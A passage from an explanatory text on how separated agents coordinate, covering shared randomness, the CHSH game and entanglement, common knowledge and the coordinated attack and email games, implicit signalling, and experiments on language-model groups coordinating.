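A function of a single bit can only relabel or rescale it, so the maximal correlation for one pair of the robots' bits is the ordinary correlation, 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. Beigi, Etesami and Gohari (2018) explain in *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* that the key to Witsenhausen's result is that any number of independent pairs has the same maximal correlation as one pair. Two fair bits with correlation c agree with probability (1 + c)/2. So whatever the robots do with their sequences, they can't agree on a fair bit more than (1 + 0.9)/2 = 95% of the time.

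Extra samples don't help the robots produce more strongly correlated fair bits. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Any rule for turning a sequence into one bit can be written as a constant plus a sum of products of bits from the sequence, each multiplied by a coefficient. A product of k bits has correlation 0.9ᵏ between the two robots. If both use the same rule, the correlation between their results is an average of these powers, weighted by the squares of the coefficients. The constant is zero for a fair bit, so the average can't exceed 0.9. For the majority of three bits, the single bits have a total weight of 3/4 and the product of all three has a weight of 1/4, so the correlation is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.729 = 0.857. Using different rules doesn't raise the limit.

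Péter Gács and János Körner had proved in 1973 that the number of shared random bits two parties can extract per sample falls to zero unless they shared some bits to begin with (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019, *Communication for Generating Correlation*). Witsenhausen's theorem is stronger, because it rules out even a single perfectly shared fair bit. Both theorems allow an exception when the observations have a common part, meaning something that varies and that each agent can work out exactly from its own data. If both robots can hear without error whether a siren is sounding, they can build a shared coin from the siren and ignore the tremors.

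A common part can be enough even if it occurs rarely. *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan, 2018) describes a source whose samples are usually only weakly correlated but occasionally match perfectly, and both agents can tell when this happens. If 1% of samples match this way, 500 samples have a 99.3% chance of including at least one match, and the agents can use the first.

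More samples can also help a little when there is no common part. In another example from Ghazi and colleagues, the agents observe (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. They can agree on a fair bit at most 62.5% of the time using one sample, but about 66.7% of the time using many. Maximal correlation rules out anything above 75%, so the true limit lies somewhere between the last two figures. Ghazi and colleagues give an algorithm that could find it to any accuracy in finite time, though they did not run it on this example.

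An imperfect coin matters more for some goals than for others. Robots that agree 95% of the time would succeed at the two doors 47.5% of the time, nearly as often as with a perfect coin. But if they had to make 100 matching random choices, using a new bit for each, they would succeed only 0.6% of the time.

A fairly short message solves the problem. Sudan and colleagues note that parties who communicate can agree on more random bits than they send. If the robots' copies of a long sequence differ in 5% of their bits, robot 1 needs to send about 290 bits for every 1,000 it has observed so that robot 2 can correct its copy.

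### A goal that common randomness can't reach

Common randomness can produce any joint pattern of actions when agents have nothing private to respond to, but not every pattern when their actions must depend on what each has seen. The best-known example of this limit is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) notes that their 1969 paper described it as an experiment and that it was presented as a game only later.

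Suppose each robot finds its own branch of the tunnels dry or flooded, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each then heads for exit A or exit B. They must choose the same exit unless both branches are flooded, in which case they must choose different ones, perhaps because each exit has only one pump. Let a₀ be the exit robot 1 chooses if its branch is dry and a₁ the exit it chooses if its branch is flooded, and define b₀ and b₁ in the same way for robot 2. A perfect plan would have to satisfy four conditions:

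- a₀ = b₀ (both dry)
- a₀ = b₁ (only robot 2's branch flooded)
- a₁ = b₀ (only robot 1's branch flooded)
- a₁ ≠ b₁ (both flooded)

The conditions for the three cases with a dry branch imply a₁ = b₀ = a₀ = b₁, which contradicts the condition for two flooded branches. Every fixed plan therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases, so it succeeds at most 3/4 of the time. The robots reach 3/4 if both always go to exit A. Neither kind of randomness improves on this, by the averaging argument above, because there is no opponent.

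With one bit of communication, the robots can always succeed. Robot 1 tells Robot 2 whether its own branch is flooded and goes to exit A either way. Robot 2 goes to exit B if both branches are flooded and to exit A otherwise. Communication is therefore worth 1/4 of the payoff for success, even if the robots could agree on anything in advance.

### What entanglement adds

Robots that carry entangled particles can succeed more than 3/4 of the time without sending messages. Two particles are entangled if quantum theory gives them a joint state that isn't a mixture of separate states for each particle. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a strategy in which each robot takes one particle of an entangled pair before the robots separate. Each robot later measures its particle at an angle that depends on what it has seen, and uses the result,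 0 or 1, to choose an exit. The two results match with probability cos²(d), where d is the difference between the two angles.

| | Robot 2's branch dry: 22.5° | Robot 2's branch flooded: −22.5° |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1's branch dry: 0°** | 22.5° apart, match 85.4% | 22.5° apart, match 85.4% |
| **Robot 1's branch flooded: 45°** | 22.5° apart, match 85.4% | 67.5° apart, match 14.6% |

The robots need to match in three cases and differ in the fourth, when two branches are flooded, so they succeed 85.4% of the time in every case. No entangled state or choice of measurements does better. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) attributes this quantum limit, which is exactly cos²(22.5°), to Boris Tsirelson's 1980 work.

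Robot 2's result contains no information about robot 1's branch or the angle robot 1 chose, because robot 2 gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever robot 1 does. If both branches are dry, for example, both robots get 0 with probability 42.7%, and robot 1 gets 1 while robot 2 gets 0 with probability 7.3%. If both are flooded, these two probabilities swap. They add up to 50% either way, which is robot 2's total probability of getting 0. The correlation between the results appears only when someone compares the two robots' records.

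This is the exception to Reichenbach's principle mentioned earlier. If a common cause had fixed how each robot would answer in each situation, it would have worked like a shared list of instructions, and the robots could have succeeded at most 75% of the time.

In physics, the no-signalling condition requires that one agent's choice not affect the other's results. For robot 1, this means P(a | x, y) = P(a | x), where x and y are the two robots' observations and a is robot 1's action, and the same holds for robot 2. Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich showed in 1994 that an imaginary device could meet this condition and still win the CHSH game every time. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank what separated agents can do with each resource and show that each step up allows some joint behaviour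 that was impossible before, though neither game shows every step by itself.

| What the agents have | Two doors with an opponent | CHSH game |
|---|---|---|
| Private randomness | 25% | 75% |
| Common randomness | 50% | 75% |
| Entangled particles | 50% | 85.4% |
| Imaginary no-signalling device | 50% | 100% |
| A secret one-bit message | 50% | 100% |

Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, question whether the no-signalling condition captures the absence of communication. Two agents can satisfy it even when one sends the other a message. In the CHSH game, suppose the robots share a coin and robot 1 tells robot 2 what it has seen. Robot 1 follows the coin, and robot 2 does too unless both branches are flooded, in which case it does the opposite. They always win, but each robot's choices, taken alone,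 look like fair coin tosses unrelated to the other's observations, so their behaviour passes the no-signalling test.

### How far entanglement helps in practice

Entanglement can sometimes replace messages completely. In the magic square game, which Cleve and colleagues also analyse, two players claim to have filled a 3-by-3 grid with 0s and 1s so that every row adds up to an even number and every column to an odd one. No such grid exists, because the total would have to be both even and odd. A referee asks one player for a row or column and the other for a single cell from it. The referee then checks that the row or column has the right kind of sum and that the two answers agree on the shared cell. Players without entanglement can pass at most 17 times in 18, while players with two entangled pairs always pass.

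A more practical case is the routing problem in *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (2026). Two routers send customers to servers, and each knows only how long its own customer's request will take. The servers do useful background work when idle and become more efficient the longer they go uninterrupted, so the goal is to leave servers undisturbed without making customers wait too long. Gardiner and colleagues trained simulated routers on this problem by trial and error. At most levels of background work, the learned entangled strategies led to shorter waits than the best possible strategies with common randomness.

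The training didn't always find the advantage. On the CHSH game, three runs got stuck at 75%, but every run passed 75% when the training also rewarded the agents for keeping their choices varied. The framework leaves out imperfect particles and measurements. If each pair has more than about a 29% chance of being ruined, which would leave the robots with unrelated random results, they do worse than with a fixed plan.

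Entanglement does not help with many team goals. If a fixed plan already achieves the best possible result, as in a matching game with prior agreement, entanglement cannot improve it. *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma* (2023) finds no quantum advantage even in some problems where agents respond to private observations, and describes entanglement as expensive and fragile.

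The advantage can also depend on the agents being fully cut off from one another. Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026), in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, study a version of the CHSH game in which the players share a fixed entangled pair and the first player's action affects what the second observes, through a noisy channel. Measurements of the kind used above are the best possible in the ordinary game, but in this version they can do worse than a strategy that ignores the entangled pair.

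## Goals that need certainty that the others will act

Two robots that choose the wrong exits miss only the payoff for success. Some joint actions are riskier, because an agent that attempts them alone ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose lifting a beam off a survivor takes two robots, and the beam will slip and damage a robot that lifts alone. Each robot's payoff is 1 if both lift, −4 if it lifts alone, and 0 if it waits. The table lists robot 1's payoff first.

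| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

### How sure an agent has to be

If robot 1 thinks robot 2 will lift with probability p, lifting is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average. Waiting is worth zero, so lifting is at least as good only if p is at least 80%. In general, if acting alone means a loss of L, an agent should act only if it thinks the other will act with probability at least L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a loss of 1 and 99% for a loss of 99.

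It is a Nash equilibrium for both robots to lift, and also for both to wait. This is a stag hunt, a kind of game in which some language models cooperated well with copies of themselves. The threshold is harder to reach in larger groups. If a task needs ten robots, and each of the other nine acts independently with probability 97%, all nine act only 76% of the time.

In this table, each robot counts only its own damage. If the robots share one payoff, waiting while the partner lifts also gives a robot −4, and the threshold falls to L/(1 + 2L), or 44%. But a joint plan that always ends with either both robots lifting or one lifting alone still has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be better than leaving the beam where it is.

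Doubts can spread from one agent to another. Suppose both robots have found the survivor, but robot 1 thinks there is only a 70% chance that robot 2 has, so robot 1 waits. If robot 2 works out that robot 1 has this doubt, it waits too, and neither acts on a fact they both know. Each robot's choice therefore depends on what it thinks the other knows, what it thinks the other thinks it knows, and so on. These doubts disappear if the fact is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

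### Two generals and a messenger

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the extreme case, in which neither agent will act unless it is certain that the other will. This is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start with no plan to attack and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

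General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows about the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived. B realises that A would not attack without it, so B won't attack either. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but the sender of the last message is always unsure whether it got through.

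To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose the generals have a rule under which neither ever attacks alone, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if it didn't arrive, because otherwise the sender could attack alone. So the generals would also attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The number can't be zero either, since they have no plan to attack if no message arrives.

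Halpern and Moses also show why a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. A general's choice can depend only on what that general has seen, so if A attacks, A would also attack in every other situation that looks the same to A. The guarantee means that B attacks in all of those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows it as well. Because this is true whenever they attack, both also know that they both know it, and the same argument applies at every further level, which makes the attack common knowledge.

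The theorem applies to more than armies. If messages can always fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without them.

### "At noon" and "at noon if the scout saw the enemy"

Despite the theorem, the generals can attack together if they agreed to do so before they separated. To attack at noon, they need only that agreement and a clock that both can trust. Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone can read the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

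The goal "attack at noon if the scout reports that the enemy is weak" is harder, because the scout reports to only one of the generals. Both can use the clock to time the attack, but the other general has to learn what the scout reported to know whether to attack.

Sometimes the generals don't need the scout's news. Suppose each general loses 4 if they attack a strong enemy together, the same as if he attacks alone. If the enemy is weak 90% of the time, attacking at noon regardless gains each of them 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. If the enemy is weak only half the time, the same plan loses each of them 1.5 on average, so they should stay in camp unless they can both learn what the scout saw.

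A public event can replace a message. When both generals have a clear view of the enemy's camp from their hills, they can agree beforehand to attack at noon if the enemy's flag comes down. Each will see the flag, and each knows that the other will too.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to explain what public events add. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both say no. Alice now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was muddy and said yes. So she must be muddy, and Bob can reason the same way about himself. When their father asks again, both say yes.

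If he had told each child in private, they would have learned nothing from the first round of answers. Alice couldn't have been sure that Bob had heard the news, so she couldn't have inferred anything about her own forehead from his "no". The public announcement was useful because each child knew that the other had heard it.

### Why real systems manage anyway

The impossibility result can seem to prove too much, since computers on unreliable networks coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses extend it further by considering timing. Suppose every message arrives either instantly or after one second, and nobody can tell which. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver knows the message. The receiver can't tell when that second began, so the sender has to wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows the sender is sure, and so on for each further level. Stamping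 the message with the time it was sent solves the problem, but only if the two clocks agree exactly. Real clocks never do, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in a practical system, or even among people listening to the same speaker.

Their explanation is that few tasks require exactly simultaneous actions. If the robots only have to lift within a second of each other, clocks that differ by half a second are good enough. When several computers store copies of a database, they record a new transaction at slightly different times. Their records may briefly disagree, but this does no harm if nobody relies on them in the meantime.

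Flexible timing doesn't help if messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that no rule can then guarantee that the second general will even *eventually* join an attack the first has begun. The generals can succeed only if they accept some risk. Suppose each messenger independently gets through 90% of the time. General A sends some messengers and attacks regardless, and General B attacks if at least one arrives.

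| Messengers sent | Chance that B attacks | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.995 |

One messenger is enough to exceed the 80% threshold. With three, the generals do almost as well as they would with perfectly reliable communication, although they are no closer to common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which accepting some risk doesn't help, even if many messages get through. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) gives a version with two generals and an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy always loses as much as one who attacks alone. Strzalecki sets this loss at 2, but a loss of 4 gives the same result and keeps the threshold at 80%.

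Only general 1 learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, general 1's computer automatically emails general 2's computer, which sends a confirmation. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 10% chance of being lost. Each general then sees how many emails their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

- **General 2 receives nothing.** Either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5), or it is weak and the first email got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The enemy is therefore strong with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%, and general 2 doesn't attack.
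- **General 1 knows the enemy is weak but gets no confirmation.** Either the first email got lost (0.1), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that general 2 received the email is 0.09/0.19, or 47%. General 2 won't attack otherwise, so general 1 doesn't attack.
- **General 2 receives one email and no more.** There is again only a 47% chance that the confirmation arrived. If it didn't, general 1 is in the position just described and won't attack, so general 2 doesn't attack either.

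The same calculation applies after any number of emails. When the enemy is weak, an average of nine emails arrive, and the generals still never attack. Making the emails more reliable doesn't help, because the chance that the last one arrived is always below 50%. The generals can do better if the loss from a lone attack is small. With a loss of 0.5, for example, the threshold is 33%, and general 1 can attack without waiting for a confirmation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) therefore assumes that the loss is larger than the gain. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

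The confirmations prevent the attack. Without them, general 1 would send one email, think it 90% likely to have arrived, and attack. General 2 would attack on receiving it. With confirmations, one of general 1's emails eventually goes unanswered, and general 1's estimate that it arrived falls from 90% to 47%.

The earlier result that free messages never hurt a team requires a common-interest goal, so it doesn't apply here. If the generals shared their losses, general 1 would also have to consider the danger of leaving general 2 to attack alone. The threshold would then fall from 80% to 44%, and general 1 would attack despite the silence. With shared losses, the rule "attack if you know the enemy is weak" remains an equilibrium as long as at least 80% of emails arrive. The paradox is therefore a greater problem for agents with different owners than for a team with one payoff.

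### Approximate common knowledge

After a hundred emails, the generals know that the enemy is weak, know that they both know it, and so on for about a hundred levels. This seems very close to common knowledge, yet oddly they behave as if they were nowhere near it. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, instead measure closeness by a minimum level of confidence, p, such as 90%. A fact is common p-belief if every agent is at least that confident of it, every agent is at least that confident that all of them are, and so on without end. Like common knowledge, common p-belief covers every level, but it allows some doubt at each instead of requiring certainty.

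Suppose an alarm sounds in the tunnels when the beam is safe to lift, and each robot independently has a 95% chance of hearing it. A robot that hears the alarm is 95% sure that the other did too. It is therefore also 95% sure that the other robot is 95% sure of the same about it, and the confidence stays at 95% at every further level. When both robots hear the alarm, it is common 0.95-belief. Lifting whenever they hear it is an equilibrium for any loss up to 19.

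In the email game, the enemy's weakness is never common p-belief for any p above 0.47, however many emails arrive. The generals are certain at many levels of belief about each other's beliefs, but have too much doubt at the next level. A single email without confirmations works better, because once it arrives the news is common 0.9-belief. According to *Beyond unison*, common p-belief with p close to 1 supports approximately the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge. Agents that can tolerate a small risk therefore don't need common knowledge, but they need a signal that leaves every agent confident that the others received it.

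### Whether people behave this way

Rubinstein himself doubted that people would refuse to attack after exchanging many messages. Strzalecki reports an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer that partly supports this doubt. People playing a variant of the email game coordinated once they had received a certain number of messages. But as they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate.

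Strzalecki explains the early success by limited reasoning, as in level-k theory. Suppose a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general 2 then attacks after receiving one email, since the enemy must be weak. A level-2 general 1 expects this and waits for a confirmation. A level-3 general 2 expects that and waits for a second email. Each extra step makes one of the generals more cautious, but a general who reasons for only a few steps needs only a few emails before attacking. Strzalecki proves that even much deeper reasoners can coordinate after some finite number of emails if they mostly expect others to reason less deeply. This doesn't explain why Camerer's players became more cautious, though they may have learned to reason further or learned from failed attacks.

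Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested 802 people on a similar problem without messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. A colleague who arrives before 9:00 can go to the canteen or their office, and one who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to their office. Meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to their offices, and making different choices brings a penalty up to 921 times larger than the one for meeting in the canteen.

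Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and must go to the office, so the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and reasons this way, so the office is the safe choice for them too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8:10. A rule such as "go to the canteen if you arrive by 8:30" doesn't avoid the problem, because colleagues who arrive at 8:30 and 8:40 would still make different choices.

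Most theorists would therefore advise always going to the office. But Bolander and colleagues found that people tried to meet in the canteen even when they had very little shared knowledge, and despite repeated penalties. They think a few levels of shared knowledge feel much the same to people as common knowledge. The equilibrium analysis doesn't describe well how these people played, but it correctly identifies the risk they were taking.

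People distinguish public events from private ones. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people imagined being hunters deciding whether to risk a joint hunt. Participants were more willing to risk the hunt after a public smoke signal than after a sequence of one-way messages.

In a newer experiment, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who both saw someone spill coffee. They judged whether one guard had reason to hold an 18-level belief of the form "she knows that I know that she knows…". When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% said yes. When neither guard could see the other, 17.5% still said yes, although the guards had no reason to believe even the first few levels. These were judgements about fictional characters, so they don't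 show how people would act with something at stake.

Even researchers who study this reasoning can make mistakes in it. While designing the experiment, two of the three authors assumed the guards had one more level of knowledge than the facts supported, and the third noticed the mistake.

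## Information carried by the effects of actions

Unlike the two generals, most agents that share a goal can observe at least part of what the others have done. This can let them achieve a goal that would otherwise require a message. In the opening example, a robot that had found a survivor under a beam couldn't call its partner to help lift the beam. Suppose the robots had agreed to meet at the main shaft at three o'clock, and that if one didn't turn up, the other would go to the missing robot's branch. Robot 1 can then stay beside the survivor. At three o'clock, robot 2 notices that robot 1 is missing and goes to its branch, where they lift the beam together.

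This is implicit communication. Unlike a radio call, it gives robot 2 no information until three o'clock, and even then robot 2 can't tell whether robot 1 has found a survivor or broken down.

### Robots that leave tracks

Balch and Arkin (1994), in *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, measured how much signals help robot teams with three different tasks. They simulated one to five robots in a square field 64 feet across, with randomly placed obstacles. In foraging, the robots searched for objects and carried them to a home base. In consuming, they worked on each object where they found it. In grazing, they had to pass over a set share of the ground, up to 95%. Balch and Arkin ran every combination of team size and workload on 30 random layouts and counted the steps the team took to finish. They stopped any run that reached 8,000 steps and recorded it as 8,000.

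They compared three levels of communication. At the lowest, the robots sent no signals, though each could see objects and other robots within 20 feet. At the next, each robot displayed one bit showing whether it was wandering or had found work, and a wandering robot that detected a working one followed it. At the highest, a working robot broadcast the location of its object, so others could go straight there. Signals carried 100 feet, far enough to cross the whole field.

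| Task | One bit instead of no signals | Location instead of no signals | Location instead of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foraging** | +16% | +19% | +3% |
| **Consuming** | +10% | +6% | −4% |
| **Grazing** | +1% | +1% | 0% |

These improvements in speed are averages, and the results varied widely between settings. The one-bit signal's effect on foraging ranged from −5% to +66%. Sending the location added little to the single bit and slightly slowed consuming. This surprised Balch and Arkin, who did not explain it.

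The grazing result has been attributed to the robots' tracks. A robot changes the ground it grazes, so any robot that comes near can see that the work there is done. Coordination through traces that agents leave in their surroundings, such as the scent trails of ants, is called stigmergy. When a foraging robot picks up an object, by contrast, a distant robot sees nothing that would help it find another.

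The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because the robots could see the tracks in every grazing run. Balch and Arkin write that implicit communication of this kind cannot be "turned off", so a comparison with and without it would be meaningless. That is true of robots in a real field, but a simulator could give each robot its own map of grazed ground that left out what the others had grazed. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that signals were useless in grazing for another reason. For example, ungrazed ground is almost everywhere at first, so a robot hardly needs help to find some.

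A small calculation illustrates how much tracks can help. Suppose two robots have ten tunnel branches to search, and each can search one branch per hour. Each remembers where it has been and picks at random among the branches it believes are unsearched.

| What the robots have | Average hours until every branch has been searched |
|---|---|
| Their own memories only | 8.1 |
| A visible mark at every searched branch | 5.9 |
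| Five branches assigned to each robot beforehand | 5.0 |

Robots with no information about each other take 3.1 hours longer than robots that divide the work perfectly, and the marks save 2.2 of those hours. The other 0.9 hours are lost when both robots choose the same unmarked branch in the same hour, because a mark comes too late to prevent that. The marks also let robots know when the search is finished, which the table doesn't show. A robot with only its own memory has to search all ten branches to be sure.

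Agents can also misread what they observe. Balch and Arkin's wandering robots kept away from one another to spread out, assuming that a robot seen in one area was searching it. In a foraging trial with real robots, one named Stimpy stood switched off between another, Ren, and the last object. Ren kept moving away from Stimpy, and so from the object, until a person herded Ren back.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

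Grazing robots leave tracks as a by-product of their work. An agent may also change its actions so that another agent can learn from their effects. Witsenhausen's counterexample is the standard model of this.

Suppose the water in a sump has to be at a particular level. Robot 1 knows exactly how far the water is from that level, but its pump is expensive to run. Robot 2 has a pump that costs nothing to run, but its gauge is inaccurate. Robot 1 acts first. The initial deviation x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Robot 1 changes it to x₁. Robot 2 then reads x₁ plus a random error with variance 1, and removes an amount u₂. The robots want to minimise

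k²·E[(x₁ − x₀)²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²]

where E means the average. The first term is the cost of robot 1's pumping, and the second is the penalty for any deviation that remains. The benchmark values are σ = 5 and k = 0.2.

If robot 1 could send a message, it would report x₀ and leave the water alone, and robot 2 would remove exactly that amount, for a total cost of zero. Without a message, robot 1 could still do nothing, but robot 2 would have to estimate the amount from its gauge. Its best estimate would have an average squared error of 25/26, or about 0.962.

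The obvious improvement is a linear plan, in which robot 1 multiplies the deviation by some fixed number α. At the benchmark values the cost is

(1 − α)² + 25α²/(1 + 25α²)

Its minimum is 0.960, at α ≈ 0.958, where robot 1 removes about 4% of the deviation. Removing about 96% gives the same value. So the best linear plan is hardly better than leaving robot 1 idle.

Witsenhausen found a much better plan. Robot 1 brings the deviation to exactly +5 if the water is too high and to exactly −5 if it is too low. This makes the water level easy for robot 2 to read, because it only has to tell the two levels apart, and an error of 1 or 2 on its gauge doesn't matter. Robot 2 then almost always corrects the deviation exactly.

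| Plan | Robot 1's pumping | Remaining deviation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear plan | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, +5 and −5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Four sloping steps on each side of zero | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |
| Robot 1 sends a message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four-step plan comes from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012). With more levels available, robot 1 doesn't have to move the water as far, though robot 2 sometimes mistakes one level for the next. The plan's score of 0.16692 was the lowest known at the time. Later searches have lowered it slightly, and *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems* (Tseng, 2019) refined the algorithm behind the best results known by then. The value of communication here is therefore at most about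 0.167. A designer who considered only linear plans would estimate it at 0.96 and might buy a radio that the robots barely need.

Nobody has written down the exact optimum, and a recent theorem explains why. Lu and Li prove in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) that for every choice of k and σ, either a linear plan is optimal or no optimal plan has a "tame" description. Tame functions include polynomials, exponentials and anything made of finitely many pieces of them. At the benchmark values the optimum isn't tame, so no plan with a finite number of straight steps can be exactly optimal. Such plans may still perform almost as well, since the theorem concerns the exact form of the optimum and not how closely it can be approximated.

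Lu and Li also find when linear plans are best. With σ = 5, k must be at least about 1.98, which makes robot 1's pumping cost 98 times as much as in the benchmark. At that cost, it isn't worth moving the water to make it readable. If σ is 0.5 or less, a linear plan is best whatever the pumping costs.

Robot 2's task also matters. Lu and Li cite a theorem by Bansal and Başar that linear plans are optimal for a family of such problems if the cost function never multiplies one agent's decision by the other's. For example, robot 2 might have to report the original water level instead of correcting the current one. Moving every level to +5 or −5 would then destroy the details that robot 2 needs. Signalling with steps works in the counterexample because robot 2 needs to know only the current level, which robot 1 can choose.

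### Adding up to a hidden number

A water level that one robot sets and another reads is a fairly clear signal, but when many agents affect the same quantity at once, each sees only their combined effect. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, devised a game, now called Group Binary Search, that isolates this difficulty. Each player submits a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round they all receive the same feedback, either directional ("too high") or numerical ("too high by 30"), before trying again.

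Suppose three players learn that their total is too high by 30. If each lowers their number by 30, the total falls by 90 and is now too low by 60. If they all correct in full again, it is too high by 120. They could instead each subtract 10, or one could subtract 30 while the others stay put. Either works immediately, but only if everyone follows the same plan. If the players had agreed beforehand that player 1 would make all the corrections, they would solve any game with numerical feedback in the second round, provided the rules let player 1 submit a large enough number.

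Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, gave the same game to language models and instructed them to reason before answering. They matched the targets and group sizes of 18 human sessions, each with ten games of up to 15 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds a group needed, where 15 means the group never reached the target.

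| | 2–3 players, numerical | 2–3 players, directional | 10–17 players, numerical | 10–17 players, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| **Llama 3.3** | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

People did much better with numerical feedback, especially in small groups, while Gemini and Llama did worse with it than with directional feedback (only "too high" or "too low"). In small groups with directional feedback, all the models beat the human average. In the other conditions, DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to the human average or beat it. The large-group figures come from only four sessions, and all of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

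Maini and colleagues trace the models' difficulties to overreaction, but average overreaction can't fully explain them. Human groups corrected about 77% of their error on average, while groups of models corrected about 139% and so overshot. A group that starts 100 away from the target and always corrects 139% will overshoot by 39, then 15, then 6, and will reach the target after about six rounds. A group that always corrects 77% needs about four. Average overreaction therefore accounts for only a couple of extra rounds, yet many groups of models used up all 15, so their corrections must also have varied a lot from round to round.

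One likely source of that variation is that the models almost never stopped changing their numbers. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a numerical game, compared with 4% in the smallest, but no model ever did. When some players keep their numbers, fewer are correcting the same error, and the total responds more predictably to those who are. People also improved with practice, needing 0.6 to 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game of the same type, while most of the models didn't improve.

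Copies of one model had the same problem as other identical agents that need different roles. They received the same feedback and sometimes submitted identical numbers. If numbers must be whole, three copies that always submit the same number can reach only totals that are multiples of three. Mixing different models made the players more varied, but neither this nor a prompt advising players to develop consistent roles made the groups faster.

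### A thousand agents and two letters

When agents only have to make the same choice, copying one another helps. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested whether language models that can see one another's choices will settle on one of two meaningless options. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly longer title.

Half of the agents started with one option and half with the other. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices under random names, and asked it to choose which option to support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

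De Marzo and colleagues had the agents choose between the letters k and z. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", which would have worked as a focal point. The researchers also swapped the two letters at random between steps, so a shared preference for k couldn't produce a consensus. Any agreement had to come from what the agents saw the others choose.

The models' behaviour followed a formula that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that a 30–20 split among 50 agents gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the majority's option is

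P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

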